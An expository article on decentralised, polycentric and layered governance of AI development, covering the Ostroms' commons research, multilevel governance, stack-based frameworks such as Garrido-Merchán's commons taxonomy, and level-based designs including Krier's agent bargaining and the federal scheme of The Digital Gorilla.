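# Decentralised, layered governance of AI development: its designs and how it compares with central and market control

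## What decentralised, layered governance means

In decentralised, layered governance of AI development, many partly independent bodies, arranged in layers, share authority over collective decisions about AI. Neither one central authority nor the market alone makes these decisions. Most of the vocabulary is older than the AI debate and comes from research on cities, federal states, fisheries and irrigation.

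AI governance concerns fairly few decisions. The first is whether to train a new model. The second is whether to release it, and in what form. A developer can offer the model as a paid service, which it can still change or withdraw, or release the model's parameters as open weights, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. The third is what rules the model must follow, such as which requests it must refuse. The fourth is how to divide compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models, among companies, universities and governments that want more of it than there is.

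For each of these, one can ask who holds the decision right, which is the recognised power to make, veto or review a decision. Different bodies can hold these powers. A developer may choose to release a model, a regulator may be able to block the release, and a court may hear a complaint about either of them.

It is not always clear who holds which powers. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The framework is voluntary, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in September it was still unpublished. Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. If developers can in practice decline the tests and still release their models, the right to release is theirs; otherwise, the federal government has a veto. California, New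 York and Illinois also regulate the most powerful models, having enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Central, market and polycentric arrangements

Under centralised governance, one body has final authority over the decisions in question. Under market-based governance, owners, buyers and investors make them, coordinated by prices and contracts. Under polycentric governance, several partly independent centres of authority have overlapping remits, and none controls the whole. The table gives invented examples of how each arrangement might handle the four decisions.

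| Decision | Centralised | Market-based | Polycentric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | A national authority licenses every large training run | The developer goes ahead if investors will pay | The developer proposes; a regulator and a compute provider can each refuse |
| Releasing it | The same authority approves or forbids release | The developer chooses, and customers buy or stay away | An independent tester reports, a regulator sets conditions, a court hears appeals |
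| Its behaviour | The authority writes one rulebook | Developers write their own terms and compete on them | National law sets a minimum; professions and local bodies add rules |
| Access to compute | The authority rations it | It goes to whoever pays most | Several public and private pools each allocate their own share |

The political scientist Vincent Ostrom drew the contrast more strictly in *Polycentricity* (1972). He called a political system monocentric when a single office can determine, enforce and alter legal relationships and has the ultimate monopoly on legitimate force. In a polycentric system, many offices each hold a limited and fairly autonomous share of those powers. A mostly monocentric system can have polycentric parts, and vice versa. For AI, it therefore makes more sense to classify decisions than countries, since a government could ration compute centrally and leave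 the behaviour of models to the market.

AI governance as a whole already fits the description "polycentric". In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, Gasser finds many centres of decision-making with overlapping responsibilities and no entity that has the final say on everything. "Polycentric" can therefore refer either to this existing patchwork or to structures that people propose to build deliberately. Evidence that the patchwork works badly is not necessarily evidence against a deliberate design.

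Decentralised governance disperses authority but does not remove it. Vincent Ostrom credited the term "polycentricity" to Michael Polanyi, who meant by it an order in which many independent actors adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Without those rules, the result is open access, where nobody has the right to refuse anybody. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, explains the difference through Garrett Hardin's 1968 example of a pasture that everybody overgrazes, because each herder gains the full value of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. A commons, by contrast, has known members and rules that they enforce. Open weights resemble the pasture in one respect, at least where no one enforces a licence, because nobody can turn away the next user.

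Polycentric governance also differs from delegation. A ministry that lets its regional offices decide can later take that power back. Allen (2013), in an account of the Ostroms' research, calls a polycentric system "un-centralized" because no centre granted the authority in the first place. A fairly simple test for a proposal described as decentralised is whether the body at the top can cancel the others' decision rights whenever it likes.

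### From city government to shared resources

The theory began in a dispute about American cities. A typical metropolitan region was governed by a mix of federal and state agencies, counties, cities and special districts, and reformers wanted to merge them into larger units. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) opposed the reformers' ideal of a single dominant centre, which they called "Gargantua". They argued that many formally independent governments could still work as a system if they took account of each other when competing, made contracts and joint undertakings, and had somewhere to take their conflicts. Whether a given set of governments did so had to be investigated case by case.

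In 1972 Vincent Ostrom rejected many readers' view that this was a market model of government, arguing that economic theory itself predicts that markets will fail to supply public goods to individual buyers. He and his co-authors expected polycentric systems to be efficient only where the units of government match the scale of the effects they deal with, cooperate on work that benefits them jointly, and have some further arrangement for resolving conflicts among them. For AI, the match of scale looks like the hardest condition to meet, because the effects of a released model cross borders.

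Elinor Ostrom, who worked alongside the three as they developed the concept, spent the following decades testing it. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010) recounts studies of policing in Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and other cities in the 1970s. She and her colleagues found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods across multiple indicators. But the right scale depended on the task, and for radio communication and crime laboratories, areas with only a few producers were more efficient.

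She then turned to shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Her team coded case studies of arrangements that had lasted, in some instances for centuries, and of others that had failed, and she looked for the specific rules that made the difference. She could not find any. The team had recorded 112 different rules just for what users may take, when and how, and success did not track particular ones. In Elinor Ostrom's *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* she recalls feeling like "a dope" before it occurred to her to look for regularities at a more general level. There were eight, which she called design principles:

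1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. What users receive is in proportion to what they contribute, under rules that suit local conditions.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check on the resource and its users, and answer to those users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
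7. Outside governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where a resource is part of a larger system, smaller governing bodies sit inside larger ones.

The fishers and irrigators did not have these principles in mind when they built their institutions, and Ostrom warned against using them as a recipe for designing institutions from the top down. Other scholars have since tested them in the field, and Garrido-Merchán is among those who apply them to AI resources.

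Much of the talk about layers comes from the eighth principle, nested institutions. In a large irrigation system, for example, a river feeds main canals and each canal feeds smaller channels. The farmers along one channel can agree on turns among themselves, but they cannot settle how much water their channel gets relative to the next one, because the farmers there have no part in their meeting. So a larger body divides the water among the main branches, possibly by quite different rules, and leaves the turns to the farmers. In Ostrom's version, monitoring, enforcement and dispute resolution are nested as well as rule-making.

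In one of her examples, from a study by Gautam and Shivakoti of the Jyalachitti forest in Nepal, different levels handle different disputes. A users' committee settles small quarrels about harvesting. Harder ones go to the user group's assembly, sometimes with help from local forestry staff. When the trouble comes from outside the group, it asks the district forest office for support. The group may also go to court over serious matters, though it had not done so when the study appeared in 2005.

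Nesting of this kind depends on the larger bodies leaving the smaller ones some freedom to govern themselves. Ostrom reports that groups no government recognises have had to rely almost entirely on unanimity to change their rules, because any member who lost a vote could call in the authorities.

In the same research, Ostrom and Edella Schlager divided ownership into the rights to enter a resource, harvest from it, manage it, exclude others and sell any of these rights. They found long-lived systems whose users had never had the right to sell. Decision rights over AI can be divided in a similar way. A research group may have the right to run jobs on a computing cluster while another body decides which jobs are acceptable and a third decides who gets access.

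### Which level, and what kind of body

Hooghe, Marks and Schakel (2020), in *Multilevel governance*, define authority as the competence to make binding decisions that people regard as legitimate. They observe that over the past seventy years much of it has moved from central states up to international institutions and down to regions and localities. Any structure with several levels needs a rule for assigning decisions to them, and the usual one is subsidiarity, which places each decision at the lowest level able to make it effectively. Subsidiarity is a principle of Catholic social teaching, and Scheirer (2026), in *The Catholic principle guiding popes through tech upheavals*, counts Leo XIV among many popes who have drawn on it in responding to new technology.

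People support subsidiarity for different reasons. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) follows the philosopher Andreas Follesdal in separating a concern for allocating tasks effectively from a belief that communities ought to govern themselves in matters that mainly affect them. The two can conflict. Rost considers an extreme case, a superintelligent AI that is better than any human institution at every task. Effectiveness would then always favour giving decisions to the AI, and the value of self-government would be the only reason against doing so.

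In practice, the right level for a decision depends largely on its spillovers, meaning its effects on people outside the body that makes it. A school can decide whether pupils may use a chatbot in lessons, since most of the consequences stay in the school. Releasing the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computer systems affects everybody, whoever makes the decision. Subsidiarity therefore supports making that decision at a higher level, perhaps above the nation, even though the principle is often taken as an argument for keeping things local.

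The idea of layered governance does not specify what kind of body should sit at each level. *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (Hooghe and Marks, 2003) distinguishes two types of multi-level governance. Type I consists of general-purpose governments at a few levels, such as town, state and nation. Each deals with many subjects, and smaller territories nest inside larger ones, so a citizen has exactly one government at each level. The structure of these governments seldom changes. Type II consists of task-specific bodies with overlapping territories or memberships, in any number and at any scale, which people set up and wind down as needs change. American special districts for water, fire protection or libraries are examples. The country had 12,340 special districts in 1952 and 35,356 in 2002, and the Houston area alone had 665 in 1992. In AI, the California legislature is a general-purpose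 body, while an organisation that only tested frontier models would be a task-specific one.

Both types limit the difficulty of coordination. When one body's decisions affect people another body governs, the two have to negotiate, and cheating becomes harder to detect and punish as the number of bodies grows. Hooghe and Marks describe the difficulty as rising exponentially with that number, though they argue for this from game theory and do not measure it. General-purpose governments limit the difficulty by being few, while task-specific bodies limit it by interacting little. The second approach works only if the bodies' tasks separate cleanly. The tasks of AI governance probably do not, because a decision about who gets compute is also partly a decision about which models will exist.

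The types usually occur together. Special districts exist because general-purpose governments pass laws that allow them, and California had 206 such statutes in the early 1980s. The types differ in what a dissatisfied person can do. Someone who dislikes a general-purpose government mostly has to argue and vote, because leaving means moving house. Task-specific bodies can make exit a more realistic check on those in charge, since exit can mean switching to another body or belonging to none.

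"Nested" and "polycentric" mean different things, although writers on AI sometimes use them interchangeably. Nesting requires smaller bodies inside larger ones, whereas polycentricity requires independent centres, which may overlap without one containing another.

### Two senses of "layer"

In writing about AI, "layer" has two meanings. It can refer to a component of the AI stack, the resources and products that companies use to build and deliver AI. Garrido-Merchán lists five: data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. It can also refer to a level of authority that governs such components, such as a local committee, a national regulator or an international body. A proposal for "a governance layer for compute" could therefore mean either a set of rules about chips or a new tier of officials.

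A design can use both. Suppose five universities buy a computing cluster together. A committee at each university decides which of its own research groups get time on the machines, and a joint board divides the hours among the five. Only the board may approve a training run that would fill the whole cluster for a month, because that run would take hours away from everyone. Compute, one component of the stack, then has two levels of authority over it.

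Suppose one of the groups wants to train a medical model on patient records. The records fall under a different component, data, which has its own levels of governance. A hospital trust decides on access, with a national data-protection authority above it. The group needs approval from the data side as well as from the board, because the board's approval of the training run does not oblige the hospital to share any records.

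## Designs that assign authority by component of the AI stack

In the medical model example, some bodies governed compute and others governed data. Several writers extend this division to the whole AI stack, because its components have different owners, cause different harms and offer different points of control. A leak of patient records could hurt the patients, and the hospital that holds the records can refuse to share them. Chips belong mostly to a few large companies and are easy to count. A developer fully controls a model's weights until it publishes them, and has almost no control over them afterwards. A biased hiring tool harms applicants at the employers that use it, whoever trained the underlying model.

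Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how market concentration varies along the AI stack using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, so both fall below that level. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms make, scores 4,174. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because a single company makes them.

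The most concentrated components are largely under foreign or state control. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law cannot reach them, so governments contest them with export controls and industrial policy. A competition authority that could block a merger between two domestic model developers might therefore have no power over chipmaking equipment.

### Early layered models

Gasser and Almeida's *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017) takes the idea of layers from engineering. Engineers make a complicated system manageable by finding out which tasks depend heavily on one another, so that they have fewer connections to analyse. Layering is a form of this in which the parts are stacked, as in the standard model of computer networks from the late 1970s.

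Gasser and Almeida's model has three layers. The bottom layer is technical and deals with algorithms and data. Its rules would cover matters such as whether outsiders can audit an algorithm and whether its data lead to discrimination. The middle layer consists of ethical principles for all AI applications that draw on human rights. For instance, an insurer's algorithm that charged people more because of their age or gender would violate a principle of equal treatment. The top layer, which is social and legal, is for creating institutions and dividing responsibility among them. One example is a proposed agency that would define AI, certify systems and exempt some research from strict liability. Gasser and Almeida expected technical standards to come first and legislation later.

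These layers are kinds of rule, not components of the stack or levels of authority, and the insurer's system would come under all three at once. The model can be used to work out what kinds of rules AI needs, but it does not show who should govern chips or training data.

A more recent framework follows the AI supply chain more closely. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026), published by the legal-affairs site Lawfare, adapts the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's 2000 division of the internet into layers. The infrastructure layer contains chips, data centres and cloud platforms, and could also include energy. The logical layer contains models, software and the protocols that connect them. In the social layer, people and organisations use applications for purposes such as hiring, marketing and policing.

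The framework is useful for comparing laws. California's law on frontier AI applies mainly to developers, so it belongs to the logical layer. The EU's AI Act covers two layers, since its transparency rules for foundation models concern the logical layer and its rules for high-risk applications mostly concern the social one. The internet's logical layer consists of shared open standards that bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force maintain. By contrast, the proprietary models of a few firms dominate AI's logical layer, and nobody outside those firms has a comparable role.

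Sabbah and Uziel present the framework as a description and acknowledge that some things do not fit it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run cloud platforms, host their own models and sell applications, and no single national or international organisation covers everything they do. Data do not fit either, because they come from activity in the social layer, are stored in data centres and are used to train models in the logical layer. A rule that hiring tools must produce fair outcomes may force a developer to change its training data, in which case a body responsible for applications would in effect be making rules about data too.

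### Metagov's points of intervention

Metagov, a community that works on online self-governance, is more interested in what people can do now. In late 2025 it published *Collective Governance for AI*, a short guide edited by Nathan Schneider of the University of Colorado Boulder. The guide breaks the making and use of AI into smaller operations, on the view that communities can handle these even if they could never manage a whole AI company. For each operation, it lists things people could try, with existing projects as examples. The table gives one project for each of seven operations.

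| Component or stage | What there is to decide | Existing project |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | Who designs models, and who oversees the designers | Apertus, an open model from Swiss public institutions |
| Data | Where data come from, and with whose permission | The Choral Data Trust, an example of sourcing data by consent |
| Training | What labour and natural resources training uses | Fairwork, which evaluates working conditions in the supply chain |
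| Context | What information a model can draw on while it works | Oz, a platform of the farmers' cooperative Land O'Lakes |
| Hosting | Whose servers run the model, and how they treat user data | Cosy AI, which uses cooperatively owned servers |
| Interface and use | What choices users and workers have | The agreement on AI that followed the Hollywood strike of 2023 |
| Public policy | How law shapes AI systems | Citizens' assemblies that use AI in their deliberations |

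The guide also covers fine-tuning, culture and the ways community-run systems could connect with one another.

The projects differ greatly in how much authority they have. The Hollywood agreement binds studios that would probably have preferred to decide for themselves. A data trust can withhold only the data that people have given it, and a cooperative server gives its members control over only their own chatbot. Of the guide's ideas, worker governance or ownership of AI labs comes closest to reaching the decisions of frontier developers, and Metagov presents it as a goal to organise for.

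Metagov hopes that small changes will reinforce each other. For example, smaller and more efficient models would be cheaper for communities to own, and pressure from organised users could change how developers train and tune models. The guide borrows the idea of feedback loops from the systems thinker Donella Meadows. It does not estimate how strong the loops are, and a large developer could presumably ignore quite a few cooperatives without any noticeable effect on its business.

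### Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy

Garrido-Merchán's scheme is the most detailed of this kind. It pairs each of his five components of the stack with each of Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles, which he treats as functions that an institution may or may not perform. The resulting grid of forty cells can be used to check, for example, whether anybody monitors energy use or whether there is somewhere to take a dispute about data.

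Garrido-Merchán argues that Ostrom's work applies to datasets even though she studied fish and water, which people use up, and copying a dataset leaves the original intact. The argument, which builds on later work by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, is that upkeep is scarce even when the content is not. Somebody has to clean a dataset, document it, host it and defend its licence. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, lose their value once the test questions appear in training data, unless somebody replaces them.

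Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy has ten recurring types of institution. In each, a defined community sets its own rules for who may use a shared resource, who must contribute and who benefits.

| Type | Components it pools | Functions it performs well | Example or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Data | Boundaries, dispute resolution, legal recognition | A trustee who manages members' data |
| Data cooperative | Data | Contribution rules, collective choice, legal recognition | A credit union, but for data |
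| Open dataset commons | Data, knowledge | Contribution rules, boundaries, nesting | Common Voice, a collection of donated speech |
| Indigenous data sovereignty | Data | Collective choice, boundaries | The CARE principles for Indigenous data |
| Federated learning consortium | Data, compute | Boundaries, monitoring, collective choice | Hospitals that train a model together |
| Public compute commons | Compute, energy | Monitoring, legal recognition, nesting | The EU's EuroHPC supercomputers |
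| Open-weight collaboration | Compute, models, knowledge | Boundaries, collective choice, monitoring | BLOOM, a multilingual language model |
| Knowledge and free-software commons | Knowledge | Contribution rules, nesting, monitoring | Open-source software libraries |
| Energy cooperative | Energy, compute | Collective choice, contribution rules | Community energy schemes |
| Public AI | All five | Collective choice, legal recognition, nesting | The Public AI Network's programme |

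Data trusts and data cooperatives both pool personal data, but they differ in who decides how the data is used. In a data trust, people hand control to a trustee who is legally required to act in their interest. They may be able to instruct the trustee, or only to leave for another trust with different terms. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation, vote on its rules and share the proceeds. Neither usually has the compute to do much with its data, and large cooperatives struggle to check how their members behave.

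A dataset can be open without anyone governing it. Volunteers recorded their voices for Common Voice under known terms. The image collection LAION-5B was just as open, but it had unresolved questions about consent and harmful content, and no rules of its own for dealing with them. A community may also have good reason to restrict access. Under the CARE principles, a people has authority over data about it, so a fully public archive of an Indigenous language could violate that people's rights.

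Garrido-Merchán then rates each of the forty cells in a "maturity matrix", on a four-point scale from nascent to mature. Data is the most evenly developed component. Monitoring is strong for compute, which is easy to measure, and for models, which have documentation standards. Graduated sanctions are the least developed function, and energy is the least developed component.

He describes the matrix as "a map, not a measurement", and some of its neighbouring judgements are debatable. For example, he rates public AI as strong on collective choice but also writes that these initiatives have not yet given users a say, so the rating seems to describe their ambition. The ten types do support his finding on sanctions, since none is rated strong on graduated sanctions. Only the data trust is rated strong on resolving disputes.

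### One cell in detail: compute and collective choice

Collective choice means that users have a say in changing the rules, and Garrido-Merchán calls its combination with compute the "most contested cell". For a public computing pool, the rules that matter are those on who may apply and how much computing time each project gets.

The main American case is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models from federal agencies, universities and companies. Garrido-Merchán rates it well on monitoring and legal recognition. NAIRR has an advisory structure, but administrators decide on eligibility and allocation, so he classifies it as a public service that resembles a commons.

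The resource has since become more permanent. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced an operations centre for it, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with $35 million over five years. The pilot has reached about 900 research teams and educators since January 2024, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The new centre will set up a user forum and feedback channels, and NSF also promised in its announcement to gather input from researchers. Neither plan gives researchers a vote or a veto, so the cell remains weak.

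More than 25 private partners have supported the pilot, according to NSF. They can presumably stop contributing if they dislike how the resource develops, which would give them influence over it that its users lack.

EuroHPC, the European counterpart, pools public supercomputers across countries, and a 2024 amendment to its rules extended it to AI training. It is the clearest case of nested governance of compute, with national centres inside an EU-level body. But its users do not set the rules either, so an institution can evidently have several levels of authority and still leave out the people who depend on it.

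Garrido-Merchán suggests three remedies, which are an elected allocation board, a council of the institutions that use the machines, and a carefully limited DAO. Suppose that biologists who run many small jobs think the rules favour a few enormous training runs. At present they can complain in the forum and wait. With a council, delegates from their universities could call a vote on capping large runs. But delegates from universities with large AI groups would also vote, and would be deciding their own share of a taxpayer-funded resource. This is presumably why Garrido-Merchán wants to keep the accountability of a public agency alongside self-government by users, though he leaves open how to combine them.

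### Nesting the institutions

No single type performs all eight functions well, so Garrido-Merchán proposes combining the types. A data cooperative would contribute its members' votes, a public computing pool its well-monitored machines, an open-weight collaboration the model and its documentation, and an energy scheme electricity and carbon accounting.

He also adds levels of authority. Individual contributors belong to a project, the project belongs to a foundation or cooperative, and the foundation is part of a wider ecosystem of standards and public infrastructure. Each level is meant to do what the level below it cannot. For example, if the questions in a shared benchmark leaked, a contributor might notice and the project's maintainers could write new ones. If the maintainers disagreed about whether to withdraw old scores, the foundation that owns the benchmark could decide. A standards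 body could require every developer to disclose whether its model had trained on the leaked questions, which the foundation has no power to do.

The case for combining components rests on Garrido-Merchán's conclusion that commons covering several components last, while those covering one are fragile. A group that shares its computers to train a model gains little if one company then keeps the weights, and open weights are of limited help to people who have neither the data nor the compute to build the next version.

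His best example is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. An open scientific collaboration trained it on a public supercomputer, released the weights and supported an unusually complete account of the model's carbon emissions. BLOOM shows that a group can do all of this, but not that such a group will last. Garrido-Merchán does not compare the lifespans of broad and narrow commons, or compare failures with successes. Ostrom could study irrigation systems that had survived for centuries, whereas nearly all of these AI institutions are less than ten years old. The taxonomy classifies institutions by what they pool and which functions they perform, but does not measure whether they make AI safer, cheaper or fairer.

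### Weak sanctions, scarce compute and free-riding

The lack of graduated sanctions matters, for example, when hospitals train a model together. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patient records and sends only the resulting changes, not the records, to a coordinator, who averages them into a shared model. If one hospital sends corrupted changes, through carelessness or on purpose, the others can only penalise it by expelling it. They would then lose the benefit of its patients' data, so they may well tolerate small offences that a warning or a temporary suspension could have stopped. Garrido-Merchán proposes a research programme to combine records of who has contributed what, reputation systems and licences that demand something in return, but he does not have a tested scheme.

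Compute is a harder problem because it involves money and hardware as well as rules. Cloud computing's fairly low score on Akimitsu's index means that several large companies compete to sell it, but the score is a poor guide to who can afford it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that in a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four specialised chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models that year.

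Garrido-Merchán's main response to the compute shortage is public pools, though he concedes that they could ease it without giving users any control. They may not ease it much at the frontier, because the compute used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months. If that continued, a public pool would have to grow about a thousandfold in a little over four years to keep its relative position. The outlook is considerably better for smaller models and for research that does not need the largest machines.

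Open benchmarks and software libraries are prone to free-riding because anyone can copy them, and the companies best able to profit from them often do little of the maintenance. Garrido-Merchán suggests licences that get users to contribute, and cites BLOOM's. But BLOOM's licence mainly forbids harmful uses and requires people who build on the model to pass the restrictions on, so a company could comply fully without helping with maintenance. He lists how to enforce such licences among the open problems.

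He is also wary of "openwashing", in which a company calls a model open but keeps its training data secret and retains sole control of the compute. He proposes judging a model's openness by its data and compute as well as its weights. This would make misleading claims easier to spot, though it would not require anyone to disclose more.

All ten types depend on people choosing to pool something, or on governments paying for a pool. A frontier developer with its own chips, data and customers can do without these pools, which then have nothing to withhold from it. Energy may be the main exception, since even the largest data centre needs land, water and usually a connection to a shared grid. Energy is also the component where Garrido-Merchán finds the least developed institutions.

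## Designs that assign authority by level, and how a decision passes between levels

Designs that assign authority by level put law at one level and leave other decisions to companies, communities or individuals. They make use of the fact that a frontier developer cannot easily do without a legal system, although it can do without a data cooperative or a public computing pool. The designs differ in how much they leave to others. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, would let private bargaining settle most conflicts within legal limits. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, would divide powers between central and local bodies, roughly as a federal constitution does.

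### Bargaining between personal AI agents

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict without a regulator. Suppose fumes from a workshop do $500 of harm a year to the family next door, and a filter would cost $300 a year. If the family has a right to clean air, the workshop will install the filter, because that costs less than the $500 or more the family would want for putting up with the fumes. If the workshop has a right to pollute, the family can offer it $400 a year to install the filter, and both are better off. The workshop installs the filter in both cases, and the initial right only determines who pays for it.

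Such deals are uncommon because of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. Two neighbours can negotiate directly, but a delivery company cannot do so with every household its trucks pass. Governments therefore set general rules. Krier considers these blunt because, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, a planner lacks the knowledge people have of their own circumstances.

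Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, expects AI agents to make bargaining cheap. Everyone would have an agent that acted on their detailed preferences, such as tolerating loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. It would negotiate with others' agents in a fraction of a second, and work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies.

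In his main example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks that enter the street. A delivery truck's agent compares that price with the cost of another route, then either pays the residents or sends the truck the other way. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to clear the road. Most of these small contracts would be enforced by reputation systems and automated escrow, which holds the money until both sides have done their part.

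Krier distinguishes negotiations that depend on willingness to pay, such as those over delivery routes, from democratic ones, such as those over a neighbourhood's character, in which everybody has an equal vote. Yet in his example of a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area, the developer buys the residents' consent. Somebody would have to decide which method applies to which conflict, and the essay does not give anyone that authority.

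### Three nested layers

These agents would work within three levels of authority, which Krier compares to Russian dolls. The outermost is the law, which would forbid any agent to help its user commit fraud, attack a hospital's computers or obtain materials for a bioweapon. The next is the companies that provide agents. Each sets its own terms, so one provider may refuse topics that another allows. The innermost is the individual user, who can tune the agent freely within the law and the provider's terms.

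The main check on providers is that users can leave. Krier expects switching to become almost effortless, so that users quickly abandon an agent that serves its provider better than it serves them. This is plausible only if people can take their data with them. Otherwise, an agent that has spent years learning someone's preferences would be hard to replace, which may be one reason he wants users to have complete control over the profile their agent builds.

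The state keeps the functions that bargaining relies on. It defines property and constitutional rights and runs the courts. If a trucking company refuses to pay a fee its agent agreed to, a court must be able to enforce the agreement. To deal with catastrophic risks, the state also has to prohibit some actions outright, because someone who intends to release a pathogen has no interest in a deal, and no price could compensate the victims. Krier describes this as a change in the state's role from central planner to "framework guarantor".

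Under this division, the state, not the bargaining agents, decides whether a model that could help someone make a pathogen can be released. The proposal is therefore mostly about how people use AI and about everyday spillovers such as noise and traffic. It contains fairly little about the development of frontier models, although Krier does oppose merging the AI companies into a government monopoly.

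### Hold-outs, inequality and initial rights

If a building project needs every homeowner's consent, any one of them can hold out for an extremely high price. Krier suggests a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept. Software then combines these sums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays every owner the same price. He argues that owners would have no reason to exaggerate, because doing so could prevent the deal and wouldn't raise their own payment.

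The owner with the highest figure can still gain by exaggerating it. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000. A common price that satisfies them all must be at least $50,000 each, or $150,000 in total. If the third owner correctly guesses that the developer would pay up to $240,000 and enters $80,000, all three receive $80,000. If the guess is too high, the third owner may end up with nothing.

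His other safeguards are stronger. Owners who keep naming extreme prices could lose voting weight or pay a regular tax on the value they claim, so a homeowner who says a house is worth $10 million would be taxed on that amount. A group that blocks a project could also have to compensate the wider public for lost benefits, such as cheaper rents. These rules would bind people who never agreed to them, so a legislature would probably have to pass them.

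To address inequality, Krier proposes that governments or charities provide a basic agent to people who cannot afford one, much as public defenders represent defendants who cannot pay a lawyer. Vouchers or a universal allowance of compute could do the same. He also expects agents to help poor communities organise, since the agents of 10,000 residents could agree almost instantly on a joint price for a factory's emissions. But a good agent does not increase the amount a poor household can bid, and Krier points out that a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply just because he needs the cash.

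That example raises the problem of initial rights. Somebody has to decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and the choice affects who ends up richer. It can also affect whether they end up with noise or quiet, because people tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Krier would start from the rights existing law recognises and leave changes to democratic politics. He admits that democratic institutions are often slow and captured by special interests, and hopes agents will improve them.

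Some conflicts would remain even if bargaining were free. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm saves on wages, but the workers it lays off spend less at every firm. With ten firms, each bears only a tenth of the lost sales it causes, so all automate more than is good for them jointly. A coalition of *M* firms out of *N* takes account of only *M*/*N* of the loss, and each member would do better by leaving. The model assumes firms cannot observe how much their rivals automate, so a contract could not hold the coalition together. The paper recommends a tax on automation, which changes each firm's incentive without requiring the firms to agree.

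The result shows that negotiation that takes little effort is not always enough. But it comes from a model of the labour market, and it does not show that bargaining would fail over trucks and noise, where a breach is easy to see. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark for whether self-interested AI agents can agree on contracts and cooperate.

### The federal design in *The Digital Gorilla*

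Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues start from the claim that four societal actors hold power: people, the state, enterprises and certain AI systems. They count an AI system as an actor if others must adapt to its operations, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. A system that screens job applicants would qualify if applicants tailored their résumés to it and employers relied on its rankings. They do not mean that AI is conscious or should have legal rights.

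The design aims to prevent any of the four from dominating the others, and it borrows from the early American debate about federalism to do so. Alexander Hamilton wanted a strong centre that could keep order, Thomas Jefferson wanted dispersed authority that protected liberty, and James Madison led the design of a constitution with elements of both. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do the same for each of five kinds of power.

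| Kind of power | What is central | What is dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Economic: allocating money, labour and resources | Strategic investment, to stop one firm taking everything | Market competition |
| Epistemic: controlling data and what counts as fact | Shared basic research and data | Different approaches to analysis |
| Narrative: shaping how people interpret facts | Standards for online platforms | A variety of media |
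| Authoritative: giving orders that people accept as legitimate | Core rights and safety protections | Local democratic control |
| Physical: using force and controlling infrastructure | Coordination of critical infrastructure | Local security and operations |

The central institutions would include public AI infrastructure and an oversight body that can demand documents. Companies that deploy AI would have a legal duty to act in the interest of the people it affects. AI could be barred from some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. The dispersed part would let a community veto an AI system after an assessment of its effects. Open-source, public and private developers would compete. Humans could override AI in high-stakes matters, and an AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless renewed.

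The reasons for this division mostly concern how each arrangement fails. Dispersed bodies cope badly with sudden shocks and may compete by lowering their standards. A central authority's mistakes affect everybody, and if it is too strict, it discourages experiments.

The listed mechanisms do not fit the theory neatly. Human override and expiry dates appear under dispersed governance, but a central legislature would probably have to impose them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues seem to sort mechanisms by purpose rather than by who would control them. The local veto suits systems that operate in a particular place. A town could refuse to let its police use a crime-prediction system, but it could hardly stop residents from downloading a model.

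The two designs would handle some conflicts differently. Suppose a company wants to fly AI-operated delivery drones over a suburb. Under the local veto, the residents could refuse. Under Krier's scheme, the company's agent would offer them money, and the drones would fly if the offer was good enough. The veto protects people who do not want to sell their quiet, but it also lets a majority block a service that a housebound minority badly wants.

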